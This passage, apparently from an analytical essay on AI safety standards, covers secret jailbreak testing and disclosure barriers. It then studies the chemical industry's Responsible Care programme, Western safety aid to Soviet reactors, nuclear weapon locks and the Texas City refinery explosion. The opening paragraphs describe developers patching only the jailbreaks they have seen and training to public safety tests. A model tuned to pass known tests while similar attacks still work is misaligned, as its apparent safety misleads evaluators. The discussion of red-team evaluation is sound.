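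A developer may block the particular examples it has seen while similar ones still work. Qwen3Guard's sharp drop in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts may have had a similar cause. To guard against this, FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, and Scale Labs uses some private prompts in FORTRESS, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. If a model resisted published attacks much better than comparable secret ones, that would be good evidence that its developer had trained to the test.

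Secret tests require outsiders who are free to run them and publish the results. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, reports that researchers who look for jailbreaks may be breaking a developer's terms of use, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from publishing what they find. Companies also have an incentive to play down the severity of the findings. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reports that even established organisations face these obstacles. A developer could make its pass more credible by giving independent testers written permission to attack its models and to publish the results once it has had a fixed period to fix any serious flaw.

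## Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

Shared safety standards for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on harm. The American chemical industry adopted a shared safety programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, ran it for about fifteen years without outside certification, and then made certification compulsory. Economists have been able to study its effects because US companies have to report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government.

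### Bhopal and the six codes

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It also frightened the company's competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote a Dow Chemical executive who realised that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

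The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and every member had to take part. The association wanted to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby the public's opinion of them.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and customers' safe use of products. They required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could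 comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled none. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Like the AI companies' pledges to the White House, the programme relied mostly on embarrassment to make companies comply.

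Outsiders had trouble checking what members did. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

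### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and considered a facility dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

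By this measure members were dirtier than non-members. They also tended to be larger and better known, and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox saw this as a sign of *adverse selection*, in which a programme attracts the participants its organisers least want. Poor performers have a lot to gain from joining an association that can't keep them out, because membership makes them look like everyone else, an effect King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen.

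The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first looks. Most of the companies that were members in 1990 had joined the trade association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind the program. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but by a smaller margin. They may have joined for cover or for help, since dirty companies have the most to learn from their competitors. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

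Membership doesn't seem to have made companies improve faster. Before 1990, members and non-members cut their emissions at about the same rate. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest, but did not test, that the programme may have led non-members to improve more than members by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

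King and Lenox also compared each company's improvement relative to its branch of the industry. Members again did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. That analysis could use only evidence from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these, with the number of members in the sample rising from 130 to 160. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement and only weak evidence that the program slowed it down.

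### Separating the programme from the companies that chose it

The difficulty in all this research is self-selection. Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members differed from the start, and a simple comparison cannot separate those differences from the programme's effect.

One way round this is to use an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore compare plants whose sister plants made membership likely with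 plants whose sister plants did not.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of plants with a sister plant under pressure are in the programme, compared with 40% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 3% more on average. The pressure has brought only 20 extra plants in every 100 into the programme. If membership explains the whole 3% gap, it must raise pollution at those 20 plants by about 15%.

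The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome other than through membership, for instance if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana. That would probably make Responsible Care look better than it was, since plants likely to be members would also be cleaner for another reason.

The version of the study published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It used two instruments besides the characteristics of sister plants: whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, and how common participation was in its industry. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate membership set a plant back by roughly three and a half years.

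An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, had found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in some analyses. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the paper found the reduction promised in the pollution code.

### Two very different estimates for accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Such accidents are much rarer than everyday injuries.

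Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had more of these accidents than other plants. The result reversed when they allowed for self-selection.

| Comparison | Accidents per 100 plants a year at member plants |
|---|---|
| Raw rates (1.59 against 1.12) | 0.47 more |
| Matching | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variable | 2.99 fewer |

Matching compares each member plant with non-member plants that looked about equally likely to join, based on measured traits such as size, pollution and past safety inspections. This removes the effect of differences in those traits, but not of differences the researchers didn't measure, such as old equipment or an unusually dangerous process.

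Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as their instrumental variable the share of a company's toxic emissions that came from a group of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules forced companies to cut anyway. A company with a large share could adopt the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment that removes these pollutants cleans the air leaving a plant but does not prevent explosions or falls, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

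By this method, the programme cut accidents at member plants by 69.3%, from the 4.31 per 100 plants a year expected without it to 1.32. If the matching estimate is right instead, the programme probably cut accidents by about 30%.

Unmeasured differences in accident risk could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The statistical model's results suggest that companies more likely to join for unmeasured reasons were also more likely to have accidents for unmeasured reasons. Matching would then compare riskier members with safer non-members and underestimate the programme's benefit. But the larger estimate depends on more assumptions, including a particular mathematical form for the unmeasured factors, and is based on few accidents.

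There are other reasons to distrust the larger estimate. The main result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. The model also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. The first figure should include the second, so at least one of the figures must be badly off.

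The instrument may also be unreliable. In data from a later period, Li and colleagues found that the share of hazardous air pollutants did not significantly predict which companies belonged to Responsible Care. They had also expected the opposite effect, with a higher share making companies less likely to join because they already faced expensive rules and would be less willing to take on more.

Even the smaller estimate would matter, because accidents in the industry cause an average of about $26 million in property damage. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate the savings at $180 million a year with matching and about $800 million with the instrumental variable. Both figures assume that all 1,037 member plants in the data were in the programme at once. The average year had closer to 600, so the true savings were probably lower.

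### Why pollution and accidents might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the split between accidents and pollution by what companies spend and gain. A company that has fewer accidents pays less for insurance and legal claims. It can often prevent accidents by making managers more attentive, and workers have a strong reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and no law covered several of the chemicals involved, so a company might spend a lot and gain little.

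Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also suggest that the programme worked by directing senior managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test either explanation. That would have required comparing companies that faced different costs, or measuring how much time managers spent on safety.

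Neither explanation accounts for why pollution would get *worse*. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have relieved companies of outside pressure, so they made less effort. They tested whether members improved more slowly, as this would predict, but not whether pressure on members had fallen or whether that caused the slower improvement. If they are right, false assurance led to more harm.

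Part of the difference between the pollution and accident findings may also come from the research methods, since the studies used different instruments. Companies also estimate and report their own emissions, while they can't easily hide a fatal accident. None of these studies separated the possible causes, so it is too early to conclude that voluntary codes generally work for accidents but not for pollution.

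The benefit for accidents may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect of membership. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that non-members caught up. Non-members had another reason to improve, because the government had introduced its own process safety rules in 1992. The original result may also have been partly due to chance.

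### What certification added

The association approved compulsory third-party certification in 2002, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to pass a first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Many critics had asked for this remedy, and it allowed researchers to compare the same programme with and without outside checks.

Li and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measured how the accident rate at member plants changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-member plants over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry equally, such as a recession or a new law.

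In the simple counts from their 2014 paper, member plants averaged 3.2 serious accidents a year from 1995 to 2004 and 3.8 from 2005 to 2010, while non-member plants averaged 5.9 and 6.0. The full analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between plants and for past inspections and fines, found no statistically significant effect. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), which covered 1,136 facilities, also found none.

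That doesn't prove that certification was useless. The 2014 estimate was 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error from about 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Member plants averaged 0.81, so the estimate is consistent with certification having cut accidents by about half or raised them by about three quarters. With 150 accidents in sixteen years, only a very large effect could have been detected.

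Certification at first seemed to work better for pollution. A 2013 draft reported that members' emissions fell after certification began, and Li and colleagues used this in 2014 to argue that outside checks help a failing programme. The finding did not hold up in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions.

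Li and colleagues suggest that certification did not affect accidents because companies already had good reasons to prevent them. This can't explain the result for pollution, where the incentives were supposedly weak. A better explanation may be what the certificate covered, although these studies did not test it. Auditors certified management practices, and the original codes had never set a level of emissions or accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste without establishing that the company produces less of it.

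Certifiers also lacked a regulator's powers. King and Lenox had argued that a voluntary programme probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which twice passed its assessments to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

When Li and colleagues studied the program independently, the trade association refused their repeated requests for membership records, so they had to assume which companies were members between 2002 and 2004.

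### Accidents and other companies' share prices

Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation, whatever it did for safety. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal. For each one, they measured how much the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from their normal movements over the next five days. Their sample had 735 companies.

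Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the program began, it was negligible. Investors had apparently stopped expecting one company's accident to bring boycotts, lawsuits or stricter rules for the others.

Something other than Responsible Care might have calmed investors around 1990. Barnett and King looked for evidence that memories of Bhopal were fading and found none. The improvement also appeared mainly after accidents at member companies, which is hard to explain by a general change of mood. Non-members benefited as much as members did.

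Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people more information. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association coordinated a quick response when something went wrong. One city manager who had visited a local Exxon plant told a reporter that he was no longer afraid. This evidence supports their explanation, but they did not measure how much information reached the public or investors.

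Share prices measure perceived risk imperfectly, because investors care about a company's profits and not directly about its neighbours. Still, spillover losses fell in the same years that member plants apparently polluted more than they would have outside the programme. The programme seems to have masked the risk from pollution, but investors may have been right to worry less about accidents, at least in the 1990s.

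### "Three times safer"

The association has its own evidence that Responsible Care works. In *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), it announced that members were "3x safer than the overall business of chemistry". It had made a smaller claim in *Workplace Safety* (2009), that members were more than twice as safe.

The comparison covers recordable injuries and illnesses among employees, most of them far less serious than the accidents the economists studied. It also doesn't adjust for the many differences between members and other chemical companies that could affect injuries. In the 2014 data, 86% of member plants belonged to companies listed on a stock exchange, compared with 30% of other plants. The parent companies of member plants owned an average of 19 plants, and those of other plants owned about six. Big companies may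 have lower injury rates because they can afford more safety staff, whether or not they follow a code.

A different raw comparison gives the opposite result. Between 1988 and 2001, member plants had about 40% more serious accidents per plant than non-member plants. This doesn't show that Responsible Care caused accidents either, because members may have had larger plants, with more people to hurt, or more dangerous processes.

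The trade publisher 3E went further than the association, reporting that members were three times safer than non-members and crediting Responsible Care for this. Both inferences are mistaken. The association compared its members with the whole industry, which includes them, so the ratio between members and non-members must be different. And we can't tell from the association's numbers how many injuries the same companies would have had without the programme. The American Chemistry Council also states on its website that it does not independently verify the data its members send in.

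The larger of the two causal estimates also happens to be about threefold (4.31 accidents without the programme and 1.32 with it). But it compares serious accidents before 2002 at the same plants with and without Responsible Care. It offers little support for a claim about minor injuries in 2026, especially as Li and colleagues could no longer find an effect of membership on serious accidents between 1995 and 2010.

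## Western safety aid to Soviet-designed reactors

In the 1990s, Western governments paid to improve Soviet-designed nuclear reactors in other countries while urging those countries to close the worst of them. This was harder than Responsible Care, which American chemical companies wrote for themselves. The donors could supply training, procedures and equipment but could not change the reactors' basic design, so even a willing operator could adopt Western safety practice only in part.

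The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the aid in three reports titled *Nuclear Safety* (1994, 1996 and 2000).

### The reactors and the donors' plan

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. In 2000, eight countries were still running 59 Soviet-designed reactors. Western experts generally agreed that 25 of them fell well below international safety standards and could not be economically upgraded. Of those 25, 14 were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and 11 were an early pressurised-water design called the VVER 440 Model 230.

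None of the 25 reactors had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that is the last barrier to a release of radioactive material. They also had poor emergency cooling and unreliable controls. Soviet designers had put electricity production ahead of safety and trusted operators to step in before anything went wrong, whereas Western designers relied more on automatic shutdown.

In July 1992 the G7, a group of rich industrial countries, agreed to pay for quick safety improvements and stronger regulators. It also wanted the riskiest reactors to close as soon as practical. But its plan set no closing dates and did not make the aid depend on closure.

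By 2000 the United States and 20 other countries and organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion in safety aid, of which $545 million was American. In 1993 the World Bank and other institutions had estimated that replacing the 25 riskiest reactors would cost about $21 billion. The aid for all 59 reactors therefore came to about one eleventh of the estimated cost of replacing those 25.

### What the donors supplied

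Operators at the Khmelnytskyy plant in Ukraine trained only from books until 1998, when the US Department of Energy gave them a simulator, a full replica of a reactor's control room. Some of the parts the plant had promised to contribute were corroded, so the Americans paid for new ones.

American experts also helped plants write a new kind of emergency instruction, based on symptoms. An operator who follows it can stabilise the reactor without first working out what went wrong. Engineers drafted such instructions for one Russian plant in 1992, but testing, training and official approval took so long that the plant had only part of the set in use by mid-1996.

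Fire was a more basic problem. Soviet nuclear plants had more than 100 fires between 1980 and 1988, and many had wooden fire doors. Donors paid for metal doors, extinguishers and firefighting gear, but Russian customs officials impounded 100 American fire suits because nobody had paid duty on them. A court gave the suits to a local fire company, which couldn't use them and passed them on to the nuclear plant about a year after the Americans had sent them.

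In 2000 Ukraine's plants still needed about 2,000 metal fire doors, but a Ukrainian company had stopped making them because the plants could not afford them. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy had allocated about $7.5 million to a laboratory near Chernobyl with about 25 full-time staff, though GAO thought the laboratory did not directly improve reactor safety. The department then promised more money for doors.

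The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trained inspectors and helped Russia draft nuclear laws. Its chairman believed that closing unsafe plants would ultimately depend on strong, independent regulators. The regulators in Russia and Ukraine were still far from strong or independent. Ukrainian regulators earned between $40 and $80 a month, less than the operators they supervised. In 1994 Russia's regulator could order a closure only if it could show that an accident was imminent or very likely. A senior official there later told GAO that RBMKs were inherently unsafe and should close, but Russia kept running them. The aid could teach inspectors to identify a dangerous reactor, but it didn't give them the authority to shut it down.

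### Whether the reactors became safer

Most people who knew the reactors thought the aid had helped. Experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna in June 1999 and concluded that the reactors were being run better and that regulators had become more competent and independent. American representatives saw the most progress in Hungary, the Czech Republic and, to some extent, Slovakia, and the least in Russia.

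Operators gave more concrete examples. A shift supervisor at Chernobyl said that the new emergency instructions made staff think about safety in their daily work. An official at Khmelnytskyy reported that simulator training had helped operators handle a real incident without shutting the reactor down, which avoided $600,000 in lost electricity sales. This suggests greater skill, but the official measured the benefit in revenue, and keeping a reactor running during an incident is not always safer.

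Nobody could say how much the risk had fallen. The plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so there was no baseline. The Department of Energy mostly counted what it had delivered, such as training for more than 6,000 operators and simulators for seven sites. In 1994 one of its officials thought the physical plants had not improved enough to reduce the risk of an accident. The head of nuclear safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that significant improvements to the RBMKs would cost $50 million to $100 million per plant. The main multilateral fund later gave the Leningrad plant, which had four RBMKs, $32 million.

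Some gains also faded. In 1991 the European Union paid nearly $14 million to train staff, repair wiring and supply spare parts for four reactors in Bulgaria, and several visiting experts thought the plant was safer afterwards. But an IAEA official told GAO that the Bulgarians' commitment to safety declined as Western staff left. Elsewhere, money problems made good habits harder to keep. In October 1999, workers at Chernobyl and Khmelnytskyy had gone two months without pay.

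The aid probably reduced the yearly risk at many reactors, because a metal door holds back a fire better than a wooden one. The evidence is much too weak to tell whether the reduction was large.

### Longer operation

The donors' most awkward problem was that making a reactor safer also made it easier to keep open. This resembles risk compensation, except that the extra risk comes from running the reactor for longer rather than less carefully.

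GAO warned in 1994 that, without a commitment to close the reactors, the aid might encourage countries to keep operating them. Two years later none of the riskiest reactors had closed, and Armenia had restarted one. By 2000, experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA had told GAO that the aid had encouraged continued operation.

In May 1999 Russia's economy minister wrote to a representative of the German chancellor to thank the donors. The minister said the aid was helping Russia modernise its nuclear plants, including the riskiest ones, under a programme that ran until 2010. A State Department official took the letter as confirmation that Russia did not intend to close any of its RBMK or Model 230 reactors.

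Some of the aid could plausibly extend a reactor's life by itself. The Department of Energy planned to spend about $8.5 million on maintenance at RBMKs, including laser alignment tools and special lathes for preparing large pipes for welding. The department insisted the work would make the reactors safer without prolonging their lives. GAO replied that any repair to a part the plant relies on helps keep the plant running.

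Safety aid can increase the total risk of a serious accident if it keeps a reactor running for longer. Suppose that a reactor would have run for another ten years without aid, and that aid cuts the yearly risk of a serious accident by 30%. The total risk falls only if the reactor now runs for less than 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14.3 years. If aid halves the yearly risk, the limit is 20 years. If aid doesn't change the closing date, any cut in the yearly risk lowers the total risk.

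### Risk calculations as proof of safety

Operators also used a Western safety method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, to argue that their reactors were now safe. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply each frequency by the chance that the safeguards fail. They add the results to get an overall accident frequency.

In an invented example, suppose that a major pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The two together damage the reactor once in 100,000 years. If the engineers have poor data and assume that cooling fails only one time in 1,000, they will estimate damage once in a million years, although nothing at the plant has changed.

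The published figure might also leave out a kind of accident. If a fire that disables the cooling would damage the reactor once in 10,000 years, the true combined figure for both kinds of accident is about once in 9,000 years, and the published one is too optimistic by a factor of about 110. Such a fire was plausible, since one at Chernobyl in 1991 did disable safety systems.

At the Vienna conference, Lithuanian officials cited overall accident frequencies to show that one of their RBMKs had become safer. Several American experts thought this was misleading. By then, nearly every Soviet-designed plant had had some form of risk assessment. According to officials at the laboratory that ran much of the American programme, people were increasingly using the results to declare plants safe, despite warnings that the figures were uncertain and easy to manipulate.

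Working through each possible accident shows engineers which pump or door to fix first, and the Department of Energy valued the method more for this than for the final number. The department held that a change in the number should count as evidence of better safety only after a complete assessment with valid data, tested software and international review. An operator who published the number without that work was adopting only part of the method, in the form most likely to give false assurance.

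### The donors' reply

The donors knew about the dilemma but thought leaving known dangers alone was worse. The State Department's coordinator for nuclear safety told GAO that all the donor countries had judged the aid worth the risk, because an accident at one of these reactors could harm people across Europe. She admitted that they realised only later that the aid might encourage the reactors' continued operation. A British expert recognised the same problem and still thought donors had to reduce the danger.

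This is a strong argument if the reactors were going to run anyway. It is weaker for parts that a reactor needed to keep running. In 1996 Ukraine closed one of Chernobyl's reactors because it could not afford to replace deteriorating components. If a donor had supplied replacements, that reactor might well have run longer.

The donors tried to avoid aid that could keep the reactors running longer. In June 1999 the Department of Energy refused for this reason to replace a main steam isolation valve at a Model 230 reactor in Russia. Such a valve can cut off the flow of steam in an emergency, so the refusal may also have left the reactor less safe while it ran.

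The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in 1993 that it was difficult to separate short-term safety improvements from upgrades that would encourage an operator to plan for the long term. Training and fire doors are relatively easy to justify, because providing them seldom keeps open a reactor that would otherwise have closed.

### Closure promises before and after EU accession

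Instead of sorting parts, donors could require countries to promise to close the reactors in return for aid. They tried this through a fund run by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, with little success at first.

In 1993 Bulgaria accepted a $28 million grant and agreed to shut its four Model 230 reactors in stages by 1998 if it had enough replacement energy. It never developed the replacement and kept the reactors running. Lithuania took $38 million in 1994 and agreed to stop one of its two RBMKs by mid-1998 unless its own safety authority granted a new licence, which it did. Both countries kept the money, and on a literal reading neither broke its agreement.

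Russia's agreements were even looser. They required safety studies and new permits but set no firm closing dates, and the bank found that Russia's regulator did not feel bound by the conditions. Under one agreement, Russia was expected to stop issuing annual permits after 2002 for one of two old reactors at Novovoronezh. Russia did not close either reactor until 2016, when it shut one of them.

The European Union had more to offer because some countries wanted to join it. To do so, they had to commit to closing, as early as possible, any reactors they could not bring up to accepted safety levels at reasonable cost. The table shows what happened to the 25 riskiest reactors.

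| Country and plant | Riskiest reactors in 2000 | Closing terms | When they closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (Chernobyl) | 1 | Agreement with the G7 to close by 2000 | December 2000 |
| Bulgaria (Kozloduy) | 4 | Grant with a 1998 target, then EU accession | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 |
| Lithuania (Ignalina) | 2 | Grant with a 1998 target for one reactor, then EU accession | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
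| Slovakia (Bohunice) | 2 | EU accession, with dates of 2006 and 2008 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |
| Armenia (Metsamor) | 1 | 2004, with a possible loan for a gas plant | Still running in 2025 |
| Russia (five plants) | 15 | No firm dates | Five between 2016 and 2024 |

In April 2000, GAO thought it unlikely that many of these reactors would close soon. By the end of 2009, nine of the ten outside Russia had closed, but none of the 15 in Russia had.

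Bulgaria shut its last two Model 230s the day before it joined the EU. Slovakia closed its reactors in the agreed years, although in 2000 no grant depended on the closures. Lithuania's second reactor ran for five years after the country joined, but by then a treaty required Lithuania to close it. In a 2008 referendum, most of those who voted wanted to keep it running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

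EU membership was worth far more than a grant of $28 million or $38 million, and no national safety authority could cancel the condition by issuing a licence. The EU also helped all three countries pay to dismantle their reactors. But unlike Russia, they wanted to join a Western institution, and their governments were probably more willing than Russia's to accept Western judgements about safety. The comparison therefore can't show that Russia would have closed its reactors on the same terms.

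Ukraine closed Chernobyl without the prospect of EU membership. The G7 had indicated that Ukraine could expect about $2.3 billion in loans and grants, but a few months before the deadline the closure still looked doubtful. The plant employed about 6,000 people, and its director opposed the closure. Ukraine's deputy energy minister complained that the G7 was not providing the money. An engineer at the plant warned that fear of an early shutdown was already affecting workers' attitudes to safety, so even a firm closing date can add some risk while the reactor is still running.

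### Aid and the need for energy

Countries had strong reasons to run these reactors even without Western safety aid. In 1997 nuclear power produced 14% of Russia's electricity, 47% of Ukraine's and 83% of Lithuania's. Ukraine and Armenia each decided to run reactors for reasons other than Western aid. Ukraine's parliament had agreed to close the whole Chernobyl plant by the end of 1993, but the country kept it open because it needed the electricity. Armenia, with help from Russia, restarted a reactor that had been shut since an earthquake in 1988.

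Western aid probably doesn't explain why Russia kept its RBMKs open either. Years before the minister's letter, when donors had completed only about 7% of their planned aid by value, Russian officials had already called closing the reactors "pure fantasy". An official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development thought the bank's grants were too small to decide whether a country closed a reactor. If so, they were also unlikely to be the main reason a country kept one open.

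Energy need cannot be the whole explanation, because Lithuania depended on nuclear power far more than Russia did and still closed both its reactors. The terms of closure and the availability of other electricity also mattered. Aid may have mattered most in borderline cases, by helping a worn reactor last a few more years or by giving a government something reassuring to tell its neighbours. GAO did not compare reactors that received aid with similar ones that went without, so nobody can quantify this effect.

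Russia's recent closures fit the same explanation. It closed two RBMKs at Leningrad in 2018 and 2020, as new reactors started up beside them, and two at Kursk in 2021 and 2024. Each had run for about 45 years.

At least four RBMKs were still running in the summer of 2026. Three are at Smolensk, according to World Nuclear News' *Smolensk's planned new units get environmental approval* (2026). They first supplied the grid in 1982, 1985 and 1990, and Russia has extended each licence to 45 years. The oldest reactor's licence will therefore expire in about 2027, but Russia does not plan to start the first replacement until 2033. It will have to find other electricity until then or extend the licence again.

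The fourth is unit 4 at Kursk. According to Теляшев's *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока* (2026), the plant was preparing to justify running it for another five years, which could make it the longest-serving reactor of its type. The director considered five years the most sensible period for both economic and safety reasons. One new reactor at Kursk began commercial supply in May 2026, and the second should start in 2028, according to РИА Новости's *Лихачев рассказал, когда заработает второй энергоблок Курской АЭС-2* (2026). Kursk's unit 3 and Leningrad's units 3 and 4 were also in service in 2025, so seven RBMKs are still operating if none of these three has closed since.

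The RBMK reactors still operating have all had major upgrades since Chernobyl, many of which Russia carried out itself. No RBMK has had a comparable accident since 1986, but such accidents are rare, so their absence is weak evidence of how much Western aid contributed.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons present a similar dilemma. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a weapon. During the Cold War, the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons to have such locks too, because an unauthorised launch could have killed Americans.

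*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, studies the sharing of nuclear weapon locks. One argument against sharing was that a country that trusted its locks might keep its weapons at higher readiness. A weapon stored in pieces is hard to steal or fire by mistake. If a government trusts a lock enough to keep the weapon assembled and close to its launcher, it may give up a strong protection for a weaker one. This effect was feared but not measured. The concern is still more direct than the one about reactors, because readiness can change in a day.

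Ding also found that complex safety methods are hard to share on paper. A country can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech or short document, but a sophisticated lock depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers from both sides therefore need sustained contact, which rivals find difficult to arrange because the same conversations could reveal how their weapons work.

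The reactor programme fits this finding fairly well. Fire doors needed little explanation once they cleared customs, but emergency instructions took years of joint work. Standards in Bulgaria declined when the Western staff left.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of these locks to argue that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. It also warns that helping China make its AI safer could help it make more capable AI, and suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting, which give away less than technical methods. But a developer can adopt a reporting procedure without the engineering skill to notice an incident, and outsiders who never work with its engineers would struggle to tell.

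## Safety culture and the Texas City refinery explosion

A procedure for reporting incidents works only if people are willing to use it, which depends largely on what happened to the last person who reported something. Accident researchers call shared habits and attitudes of this kind *safety culture*. A short definition is "the way we do things around here". Britain's Health and Safety Executive defines it more fully as the values, attitudes, skills and patterns of behaviour that determine how committed an organisation is to managing safety and how well it does so.

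The psychologist James Reason argued that an organisation can avoid accidents only if its managers hear about errors and near misses. Staff must therefore trust managers to protect people who report mistakes and to punish only reckless or similarly serious behaviour. Reason called this a "just culture". Such trust takes a long time to build and is easy to destroy.

A safety culture is harder to copy than a rule or a device because it depends on employees' trust. A company can buy an alarm or adopt a competitor's rulebook in a day, but it has to earn trust, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it has. Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell note in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture* that researchers still have no agreed definition of safety culture, although regulators of North American construction increasingly want companies to demonstrate a good one.

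### The explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed what happened in its final report two years later.

Operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the start-up instructions. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Nobody had calibrated the level sensor correctly for that liquid. A separate high-level alarm had jammed, and the glass gauge was too dirty to read.

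The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened relief valves that sent it to a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The stack, a 1950s design, had no flare to burn the vapour safely, so liquid shot out of the top and formed a flammable cloud. A pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. The contractors who died were working in and around temporary office trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

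Managers knew before the start-up that the level sensor, the gauge and a pressure valve were faulty. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted. BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. In 2002 its engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

### Warnings before the explosion

The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the refinery's owners had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the level sensor. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

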